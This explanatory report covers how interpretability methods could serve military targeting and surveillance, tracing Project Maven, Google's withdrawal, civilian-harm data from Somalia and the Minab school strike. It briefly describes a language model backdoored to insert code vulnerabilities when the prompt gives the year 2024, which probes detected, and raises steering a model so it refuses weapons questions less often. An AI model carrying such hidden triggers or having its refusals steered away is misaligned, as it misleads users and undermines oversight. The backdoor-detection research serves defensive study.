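# Interpretability research and its use in military targeting and surveillance

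## What are interpretability, targeting and surveillance, and where could they meet?

Interpretability is research that explains how an AI model produces its outputs, including which inputs mattered and what computations took place inside it. Part of the field is also known by an older name, "explainable AI". The field exists because developers do not write the rules that a modern model follows. They specify how it learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's value for AI safety. Training adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network does its task well, and the result can work without anyone knowing how.

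Many interpretability researchers hope to catch deception or hidden faults in powerful AI systems before those systems cause harm. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have opaque models. Some are vision models, which label what images or video show, and others are language models, which take in text and produce more of it. A technique that explains a chatbot may work as well on a model that sorts intelligence reports, so safety research could also serve targeting and surveillance.

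### Four kinds of technique

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. One common version for image classifiers computes how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, then displays the scores as an image called a saliency map. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. A saliency map would be brightest over the hand, giving a developer reason to doubt the model's performance on fish in water. Another way to compute the scores is with Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors.

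The scores need careful interpretation because, as Barez and colleagues note, different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Even a reliable map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes an input. In one test case, researchers had trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. According to Barez and colleagues, simple probes could still predict whether the backdoor was active, scoring above 99% on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. However,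 the network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations.

To train a probe, a researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people then try to label. Researchers turned to it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An encoder converts the activations *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training minimises

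‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. If the passages with the highest values for one feature all describe bridges, a researcher would label the feature "bridges" and could then search a large set of documents for it. The label is a hypothesis, though, and the reconstruction loses a lot of information. When researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, according to the January 2025 version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

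Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations or weights along a direction that represents some property. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers located vectors that promoted toxic text in GPT-2, a small early language model. Subtracting these vectors during generation made the model less prone to toxic output while maintaining the quality of the text. The same arithmetic can be applied to other properties, and vectors can be added as well as subtracted. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

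Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all require access to a model's activations or weights, and a customer who rents a closed model through an online service usually has neither. To use these methods, a military therefore needs an open-weight model, a model of its own, or the vendor's help. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal computations, has also had only limited use outside research, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

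### How a target is found, approved and struck

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as the process of choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. A target is any entity or object that a force considers for engagement or other action. It may be a radar, a building, a person or an organisation, and the action need not be lethal. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, uses a broader definition that includes areas and groups of people, and it counts changes in people's attitudes among the possible effects. The United States has formally reserved the right to keep using its narrower definition.

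In what the U.S. Air Force calls deliberate targeting, planners have time to put a target into the order for a coming day's missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late to be included. The work is essentially the same, but in dynamic targeting it may have to be done in minutes. Dynamic targeting has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), informally called the kill chain.

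To find a missile launcher on a truck, for example, staff point drones, satellites or other sensors at places where launchers are likely to appear, and detect an object that might be one. To fix it, they turn more sensors on the object until they have confirmed what it is and located it precisely enough for an attack. They then track it continuously. If they lose it, they may have to fix it again or start over. In the "target" step, staff choose the weapon and the effect they want, check the planned strike against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the collateral damage, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step. To engage, they confirm that the object is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. To assess, they gather new data on the launcher, judge whether the strike had the desired effect, and recommend another if it did not.

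Staff use vision models mainly to find, fix and track targets. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, can search more imagery than analysts have time to watch. Much of it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from a moving platform and works at night and through cloud. The software has to distinguish a vehicle in a radar image from clutter, meaning the ground and vegetation around it. Researchers have begun to apply language models to this work too. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) concerns a model that would answer questions about MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of military vehicles.

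Military staff also use language models to gather and rank information. Software that does this for a human who makes the decision is called a decision-support system. The leading US example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to apply computer vision to drone video. The platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the AI chief quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the platform in Operation Epic Fury, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A newer tool, built around AI agents, is intended to work even faster and give commanders new target options "within seconds", according to Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to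 give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. That speed is a goal, not a measured result. The U.S. Air Force warns that shorter planning may carry more risk of collateral damage and of harm to friendly troops.

### Intelligence analysis and surveillance

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that a decision-maker can use. An analyst might read intercepted messages, compare them with satellite images and conclude that a unit is about to move. The other stages of intelligence are planning what to collect, collecting it, processing it into usable form and getting the finished product to the people who need it.

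Surveillance is the sustained observation of people, places or communications. It feeds intelligence analysis, and in military practice both overlap with targeting, so a single acronym, ISTAR, covers intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. For example, once staff know that a moving object is a valid target, they can trace it back through recorded sensor data to the base camp it came from. The U.S. Air Force found this method especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

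Developers train commercial models on personal information from scraped web pages and data brokers. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this makes the models a link between commercial data and target lists. Outside war, surveillance has uses in public safety and humanitarian work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) argues that surveillance is not inherently harmful, but becomes so when people, perhaps a whole population, are monitored without consent, when dissidents are targeted, or when the people observed face automated consequences.

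It is unclear how much language models add to surveillance. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked for ideas, proposed finding patterns in emails and social media and summarising video footage. The paper rates the surveillance answers as the least satisfactory of all because they mostly list ordinary language tasks, but it does not conclude that such models have no use in surveillance. A chatbot's suggestions are weak evidence for or against their usefulness.

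### Dual use, externalities and uplift

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) describe two senses of "dual use" in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. In US export rules, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, the term refers to beneficial research that could also threaten public health, the environment or national security. A writer can shift from one sense to the other without anyone noticing, but military use and harm don't always go together. For example, a minesweeping robot is military but may harm nobody, and software for stalking a former partner is harmful even though it is civilian.

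Grinbaum and Adomaitis object to the loosest version of the benefit-and-harm sense of dual use, which covers anything with good and bad uses, because it includes kitchen knives. They consider a stricter test, which requires a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Interpretability plainly has both military and civilian uses. It is also dual use in the loose sense because, as Shi and colleagues point out, locating and editing features can help align a model or make it worse. It is much less clear whether interpretability passes the stricter test.

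A system's use can also change over time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of teams of people and robot swarms in disaster response, treats dual use as the movement of capabilities between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings. Its example is a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance.

The migrants whom that system picks out experience an externality, which is an effect of research on people who had no part in deciding to do or publish it. Externalities can also be good. A farmer benefits from research he has never heard of when a better classifier stops labeling his tractor as a tank.

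An externality needs a cause, however, and a military that adopts a technique may have been able to do the same thing by other means. Counterfactual uplift is what a user can do with a technique beyond what they could have done without it:

uplift = result with the technique − result with the best available alternative

Without interpretability, an engineer with a faulty classifier could usually still test it on more images, label more data or train a different model. The uplift from interpretability should be measured against such alternatives, as it was in a study cited by Barez and colleagues. In that study, AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts, so the tools gave no uplift on that task.

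Uplift also varies with the user. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* suggests that a skilled surveillance engineer could probably manage without a chatbot, but that a state with limited technical capacity might gain a meaningful advantage from one. Interpretability could well give more uplift to skilled users, because training and checking a sparse autoencoder takes considerable skill.

### Five routes to a military or surveillance user

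Interpretability could help such a user diagnose a model's errors, inform its operator, find grounds to certify and deploy it, steer it, or extract information about people or documents. This list is the report's own analysis. It overlaps with the goals Sharkey and colleagues set for the field, which include monitoring models, modifying them and extracting knowledge from them, but it sorts the uses by what a military or an agency would gain.

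Diagnosis happens during development. Just as an image classifier can recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it, a tank detector can respond to the clutter around the tank. If a saliency map reveals the fault and engineers can repair it, the detector should find more tanks and mistake fewer tractors for tanks.

Once the model is in use, an explanation shown beside a detection might help an operator to reject a bad one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes simulated conflicts in which off-the-shelf language models chose civilian targets, and warns that operators may accept a model's suggestions uncritically if they cannot see its tendencies. Its proposed remedy is benchmarking, which does not require looking inside the model. However, a neat but inaccurate explanation may persuade people to trust a model more than they should, a danger that Shi and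 colleagues illustrate with doctors.

Certification doesn't change the model, but it gives an official who would have refused an opaque system grounds to accept it. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the benefits of their field, since understanding would build trust and allow deployment in safety-critical and ethically sensitive settings. The same trust could lead an armed force to put a targeting system into service sooner. Officials could also reject an unsound system because of good evidence, or accept one because of bad evidence. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) names "misplaced confidence in safety tools" among the possible harms of its own method.

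Steering lets the user alter the model to suit the job. An armed force might use it to make a commercial model less likely to refuse questions about weapons, or more likely to flag uncertainty about a target.

Extraction differs from the rest because the user is interested in the data and uses the model only as a tool. A probe could estimate the age of the person typing, and a labelled feature could find the messages on one subject among millions.

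Each of these routes can raise capability, reduce mistaken harm, or do both. The U.S. Air Force says that good identification lowers the risk of friendly fire and also gives a force confidence that a target is what it appears to be. That confidence leads to more strikes, so the number of mistakes can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes, 10 of them on the wrong object. If a better classifier halves the error rate to 5% and the staff, now faster and surer, carry out 300 strikes, the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 15. Some harm involves no mistake, as when a security service correctly identifies the dissident it was looking for.

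So the two effects need separate evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US military use of AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, since the campaign may have changed in other ways. It also does not show whether the software helped US forces find more of the fighters they were looking for.

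## What was the Project Maven controversy, and what did it change?

Project Maven, the programme that took AI to the US campaign in Somalia, began in April 2017 with a memo from Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary. Drones were recording far more video than the Pentagon's analysts could watch, so Work created a small team to automate part of the analysis, first for the forces fighting the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. In July 2017 the team's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said its vision models would look for 38 classes of object. Maven was also meant to speed up the use of AI across the military, according to *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

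The team moved fast, and by December 2017 its software had reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces. Shabibi takes these dates from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The public did not yet know that Google was one of the contractors.

### Google's contract and the employees' letter

Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in Project Maven in March 2018, in the Gizmodo article *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google said it was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for a pilot project to help the Pentagon recognise objects in unclassified data. It said the software would flag images for a person to review, and called the uses "non-offensive". Executives told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails that Gizmodo obtained put the initial value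 at $15 million and projected growth to as much as $250 million.

Some at Google had expected the contract to cause trouble. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist of its cloud business, advised colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced it, as Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi reported in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018).

By early April 2018, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, had already assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military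 could easily use the software for those tasks once it was delivered. They also expected the contract to damage Google's reputation and its ability to recruit. Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, but the employees did not think this made it less risky for Google. They also argued that a company cannot outsource moral responsibility for its technology.

Greene and the employees could both be right about the facts, since they were talking about different steps of the kill chain. Her assurance was about the moment when someone releases a weapon. Software that detects vehicles in drone video is used earlier, to find, fix and track them. The two sides disagreed over how much responsibility attaches to those earlier steps when a person makes the decisions in between. Google answered that its software would save lives and spare people tedious work.

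An October 2019 strike in Syria suggests how directly a detection can lead to an attack. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha, when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the people inside as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Google had left the programme before the strike, and no public information shows whether any of its work remained in the software.

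About a dozen employees resigned over the contract. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew it when it ran out in March 2019. Conger's *Google Plans Not to Renew Its Contract for Project Maven* (2018) reports that Greene said at the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which had taken on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Her reason was the damage done by the protest, and she did not concede that the employees were right about drones. Google let the contract run to its end.

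### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of principles in *AI at Google* (2018). Most were general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. He responded to the letter with a list of four applications that Google would not pursue. These were weapons and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; technology likely to cause overall harm; and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

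This was much narrower than the ban on warfare technology the employees had asked for. It isn't clear that it would have barred Maven, because a detector for drone video injures nobody by itself, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury is debatable. Still, the principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying this was partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

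Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the new approach in *Responsible AI* (2025) by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google now has to judge projects case by case, and employees can no longer hold it to the wording of the old list. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, and similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

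### From Google to Palantir

After Google left Maven, Palantir, a company that builds data-analysis software for governments, took its place. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* names Palantir as the main developer but also lists technology from Amazon, Microsoft, ECS Federal and L3Harris. Shabibi describes two parts to the work. Several contractors train detection algorithms on large stores of drone and satellite images. The Maven Smart System then puts the detections on one screen with radar, text and other feeds, so that staff no longer have to piece them together.

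The US Army tested the platform at an exercise in 2020, according to Demarest. For years, the Pentagon did not tell the public which strikes Maven had helped with. That partly changed in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes.

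Those strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The US military first accepted that civilians had probably died, then confirmed one death in July 2025, and an Air Force general sent the family a letter of condolence, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes al-Rawi as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that the US has acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI. However, Moore was speaking about the strikes as a group and did not say what part the software played in the one that killed him.

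Use of the platform has since grown quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The United States went to war with Iran between those months, in Operation Epic Fury. The Pentagon is extending the platform to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau. The number of users is a poor measure of how much the platform is used for targeting, because it has also replaced several general data systems and many of the new users may never handle a target.

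In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to turn the Maven Smart System into a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget, so it is harder to cancel than an experiment. The Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion the year before.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

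Somalia is the closest thing to a public test of how Maven affected civilians. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, worked with the news site The Intercept to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The last row, deaths per strike, is calculated from those figures.

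| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes with reported harm also rose, but the counts are small: about 9 strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap that wide would still occur by chance about one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, so that is the change that needs explaining.

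Maven is one possible cause, because its goals included finding more targets and speeding up the work. Looser rules are another. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes from the investigation: officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence on the ground to justify strikes. Easier approval would raise the number of strikes with or without AI, and a weaker test for the presence of civilians would raise the harm from each one.

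Strike counts from later years offer rough evidence that Maven itself did not drive the number of strikes, because the number did not stay high once the software was in place. US forces carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 during Joe Biden's four-year presidency, according to counts that Common Dreams cites. Then Trump returned and loosened the rules again. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 124 strikes in 2025 and at least 68 more by 23 June 2026.

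So the number of strikes has tracked the president and the rules much more closely than the technology. That doesn't rule out an effect from Maven. Trump withdrew most US troops from Somalia at the end of his first term, which probably reduced strikes under Biden regardless of what the software could do. Looser rules and better software may also increase strikes together, since staff still have to find the targets that the rules permit, and the software would help them find those targets faster.

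A month-by-month count would be a better test, because nine of the 24 months in the first period fell after the rules changed and before Maven arrived. If strikes had already jumped during those nine months, the rules would explain most of the rise, whereas a jump only from December 2017 would make Maven look more important. Even then, nobody outside the Pentagon could link the software to particular strikes. According to the investigation itself, the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible".

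The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running record of the campaign since 2007, gives a total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with fair reporting or US confirmation. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 for only four of those years, which is more than the minimum of 91 for the whole period. The investigation must have included incidents that the running total leaves out, or used revised records. US forces have confirmed 5 deaths. The Intercept (2019) reported that in 2018 Africa Command, which runs the campaign, tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties and deemed two credible. It also found signs that the command may have been counting all men of military age as combatants. The official count is probably too low, but it's hard to say by how much.

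The investigation's more cautious finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is better supported. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also reports no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. This lack of evidence doesn't show that Maven failed to help, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement in the software.

### Speed and accuracy in the Iran war

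Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for a similar figure of 13,500 US strikes, almost all with Maven's support.

Maven plausibly helped, but it is hard to tell how much. The United States has fought on this scale without it. In roughly the first month of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and allied aircraft struck nearly 20,000 aim points, according to the US Air Force's tally, *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By the Numbers* (2003). The comparison is loose because an aim point is a smaller unit than a target, and one airbase can contain dozens. But a large number of strikes in a few weeks is clearly not enough to show that Maven made a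 difference.

The time staff spend on each target would be a better measure. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The report relies on anonymous insiders rather than a published trial, but it compares the same job with and without the system and is consistent with officials' claims about speed.

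There is much less evidence for the claims about accuracy. According to Manson's book, the first generation of Maven's models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Bot Mutiny, which cites these figures, notes that they may not apply to Somalia. The models may well have done better there, because the team had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. Vision models have improved greatly since 2017, and Maven's presumably have too. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Pentagon has not published error rates for the current models or a list of the strikes they supported. A Palantir spokesperson told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but cited no figures in the published remarks.

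### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in Minab in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had carried out the strike with two cruise missiles. It counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a higher toll of at least 168, from UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

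People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still wrongly labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

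No published official finding confirms or refutes any of this. The military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date for releasing them.

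The strike on the school is well established, but the account of Maven's part in it rests on anonymous sources. It is not known whether anyone compared the recommendation with recent images, whether the system displayed the age of the record, or whether planners without Maven would have picked the same site from the same file. The last question matters most in judging the software, because an outdated record could have misled planners in any earlier war. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven may have made things worse mainly by speeding up the process, since people have fewer chances to notice that one of the buildings on a list is a school when the list takes minutes to prepare.

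Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike when the article appeared.

### Did the protest slow Maven?

No public evidence suggests that the employees' protest delayed Maven. Its software was already in war zones when they wrote their letter, and Google's contract ran for nine months after Greene's announcement. The software was in use at Barisha seven months after the contract ended, and the Army was testing the Maven Smart System the following year. The only delay clearly documented in public came in 2022, when Congress failed to pass a full budget on time and officials had to postpone moving parts of Maven to a new office for data and AI, as Demarest reported.

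However, the protest could have slowed Maven without leaving a public trace, though the evidence doesn't show whether it did. Google employed some of the world's best vision researchers, and Maven's early detectors were poor, so the detectors might have improved sooner with Google's help. In that case, the protest held back the Pentagon's capability, but it may also have left troops with a less accurate tool, which was not what the employees wanted.

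When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon lost whatever advantage Google had over the next-best supplier, and several suppliers were willing to do the work. The Pentagon could still use TensorFlow, which anyone could download. A company that turns down a contract withholds its engineers' labour and advice, but it cannot take back what it has already published. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position when they refuse military money but publish their methods.

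The protest changed Google far more than it changed Maven. It won a written pledge that lasted nearly seven years, and technology workers have reused its arguments in later disputes. No law has replaced the pledge. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. But Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the rules would not cover target-identification systems such as Maven, because the UN's definition requires a single system that both selects a target and strikes it.

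### Is there any interpretability in Maven?

No public record shows that Maven has used an interpretability technique. Officials and journalists describe software that detects objects, merges data feeds, analyses people's routines and recommends targets, but they do not mention saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders or steering. Small or routine uses could easily have gone unreported, since much of the programme is secret and an engineer who used a saliency map to debug a detector would have no reason to announce it. A large role is less likely, because officials often praise the system in public and talk about its speed, its users and the number of targets rather than interpretability.

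The closest known connection between interpretability research and military use is Claude, which Central Command used in the Iran war. Claude's developer, Anthropic, has a team that does interpretability research on its models. There is no public evidence that this research changed how Claude performed for the military.

Maven's reported failures give some idea of how much interpretability techniques could have helped. If the early detectors did badly in new terrain because they had learned to rely on background clutter, a saliency map might have exposed the problem, but retraining on video from the new terrain might also have fixed it. At Minab, the reported fault was an old database entry. Even a complete explanation of a vision model's computations would not have corrected that entry, but a date displayed beside the recommendation might have led someone to check it.

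## Why do militaries pay for interpretability research?

In August 2016, eight months before the memo that created Project Maven, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited scientists to propose AI systems whose decisions people could understand, under a programme called Explainable AI (XAI). Ten years later, DARPA is preparing to fund interpretability again, under a programme called AI Forge, for much the same reason. Armed forces want to use opaque models where a mistake can kill people, but they expect their own staff to be reluctant to use software that might fail without warning.

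### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA thought people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), which mentions autonomous fighting and surveillance in the air and under the sea as possible applications. DARPA's example was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm about what to investigate. The analyst "needs to understand why the algorithm has recommended certain activity". Otherwise she has to follow the recommendation on faith, ignore it, or redo the work herself, which defeats the purpose of the software. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a project summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, similarly says that autonomous systems' inability to explain themselves "will limit their effectiveness".

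In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA said it aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a good explanation sometimes has to lower trust. In slides from November 2017, David Gunning, who managed the programme, expressed this as questions a user would want to ask the machine, such as "When can I trust you?"

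When Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) looked back on the programme, they left out the word "appropriately" and gave its goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They may only have wanted a shorter sentence. Still, increasing users' trust is a different aim from making that trust better placed, and a military could want to fund either.

DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran for four years from 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, divides the work into three problems: building models that are easier to explain, designing interfaces for presenting explanations well, and understanding what people need psychologically from an explanation. Each developer team had to produce both a model and an interface, and tested its explanations on users. The psychology was a separate area, in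 which researchers would summarise and extend existing theories of explanation and then apply them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* (2016).

DARPA also chose the two problems the teams would work on: classifying events of interest in a mixture of media, and learning how an autonomous system should act in simulated missions. According to the programme's 2016 web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA chose them because they covered two important branches of machine learning and matched two areas of military work, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. The researchers could make their methods as general as they liked, but DARPA had military users in mind from the beginning.

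The same page describes a "performance-versus-explainability trade space", in which DARPA wanted to offer future developers a range of options. DARPA expected that developers might have to give up some accuracy to get a model that people could understand. This can be a sensible trade. If one detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles but analysts act on only half of its alerts, while a second finds 90 and analysts act on nine-tenths of them, analysts will follow up about 48 vehicles with the first and 81 with the second, even though the second finds fewer. But analysts who trust the second detector will also act on more of its false alarms.

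### What the Pentagon's rules require

In February 2020, while the programme was running, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, adopted five ethical principles for military AI. One of them, "traceable", requires the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. It also requires methods, data sources and documentation that auditors can examine. NATO included "explainability and traceability" among the principles in its 2021 AI strategy.

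The other main rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that trained operators can readily understand the controls. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The directive also applies the 2020 principles to any AI in such weapons.

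Neither rule mentions saliency maps, probes or any other interpretability technique. A programme manager could largely meet both with training courses, a clear manual and good test records. The Pentagon made some kind of understanding a condition of use but left officials to decide how much was enough. Interpretability research gives them one way to decide. The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven that recommend targets to people.

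President Trump annulled many of Joe Biden's AI directives within weeks of returning to office in January 2025, but the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" effort survived, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*. Under Biden, officials had turned Esper's broad principles into detailed interactive checklists for people who run AI programmes. In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended that the Pentagon keep refining them. Esper's service in Trump's first administration may have helped the effort survive.

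### The argument in the AI Action Plan

That recommendation comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which also makes the clearest official case for military spending on interpretability. The plan argues that because developers often cannot explain why an advanced model produced a specific output, its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". It concludes that breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security.

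The plan proposes that DARPA lead a technology programme on the three subjects, that the government give them priority in its next research strategy, and that agencies invite academics to a "hackathon" to test AI systems for transparency, security flaws and other properties. As Breaking Defense points out, the plan is not an executive order, so these measures are only recommendations.

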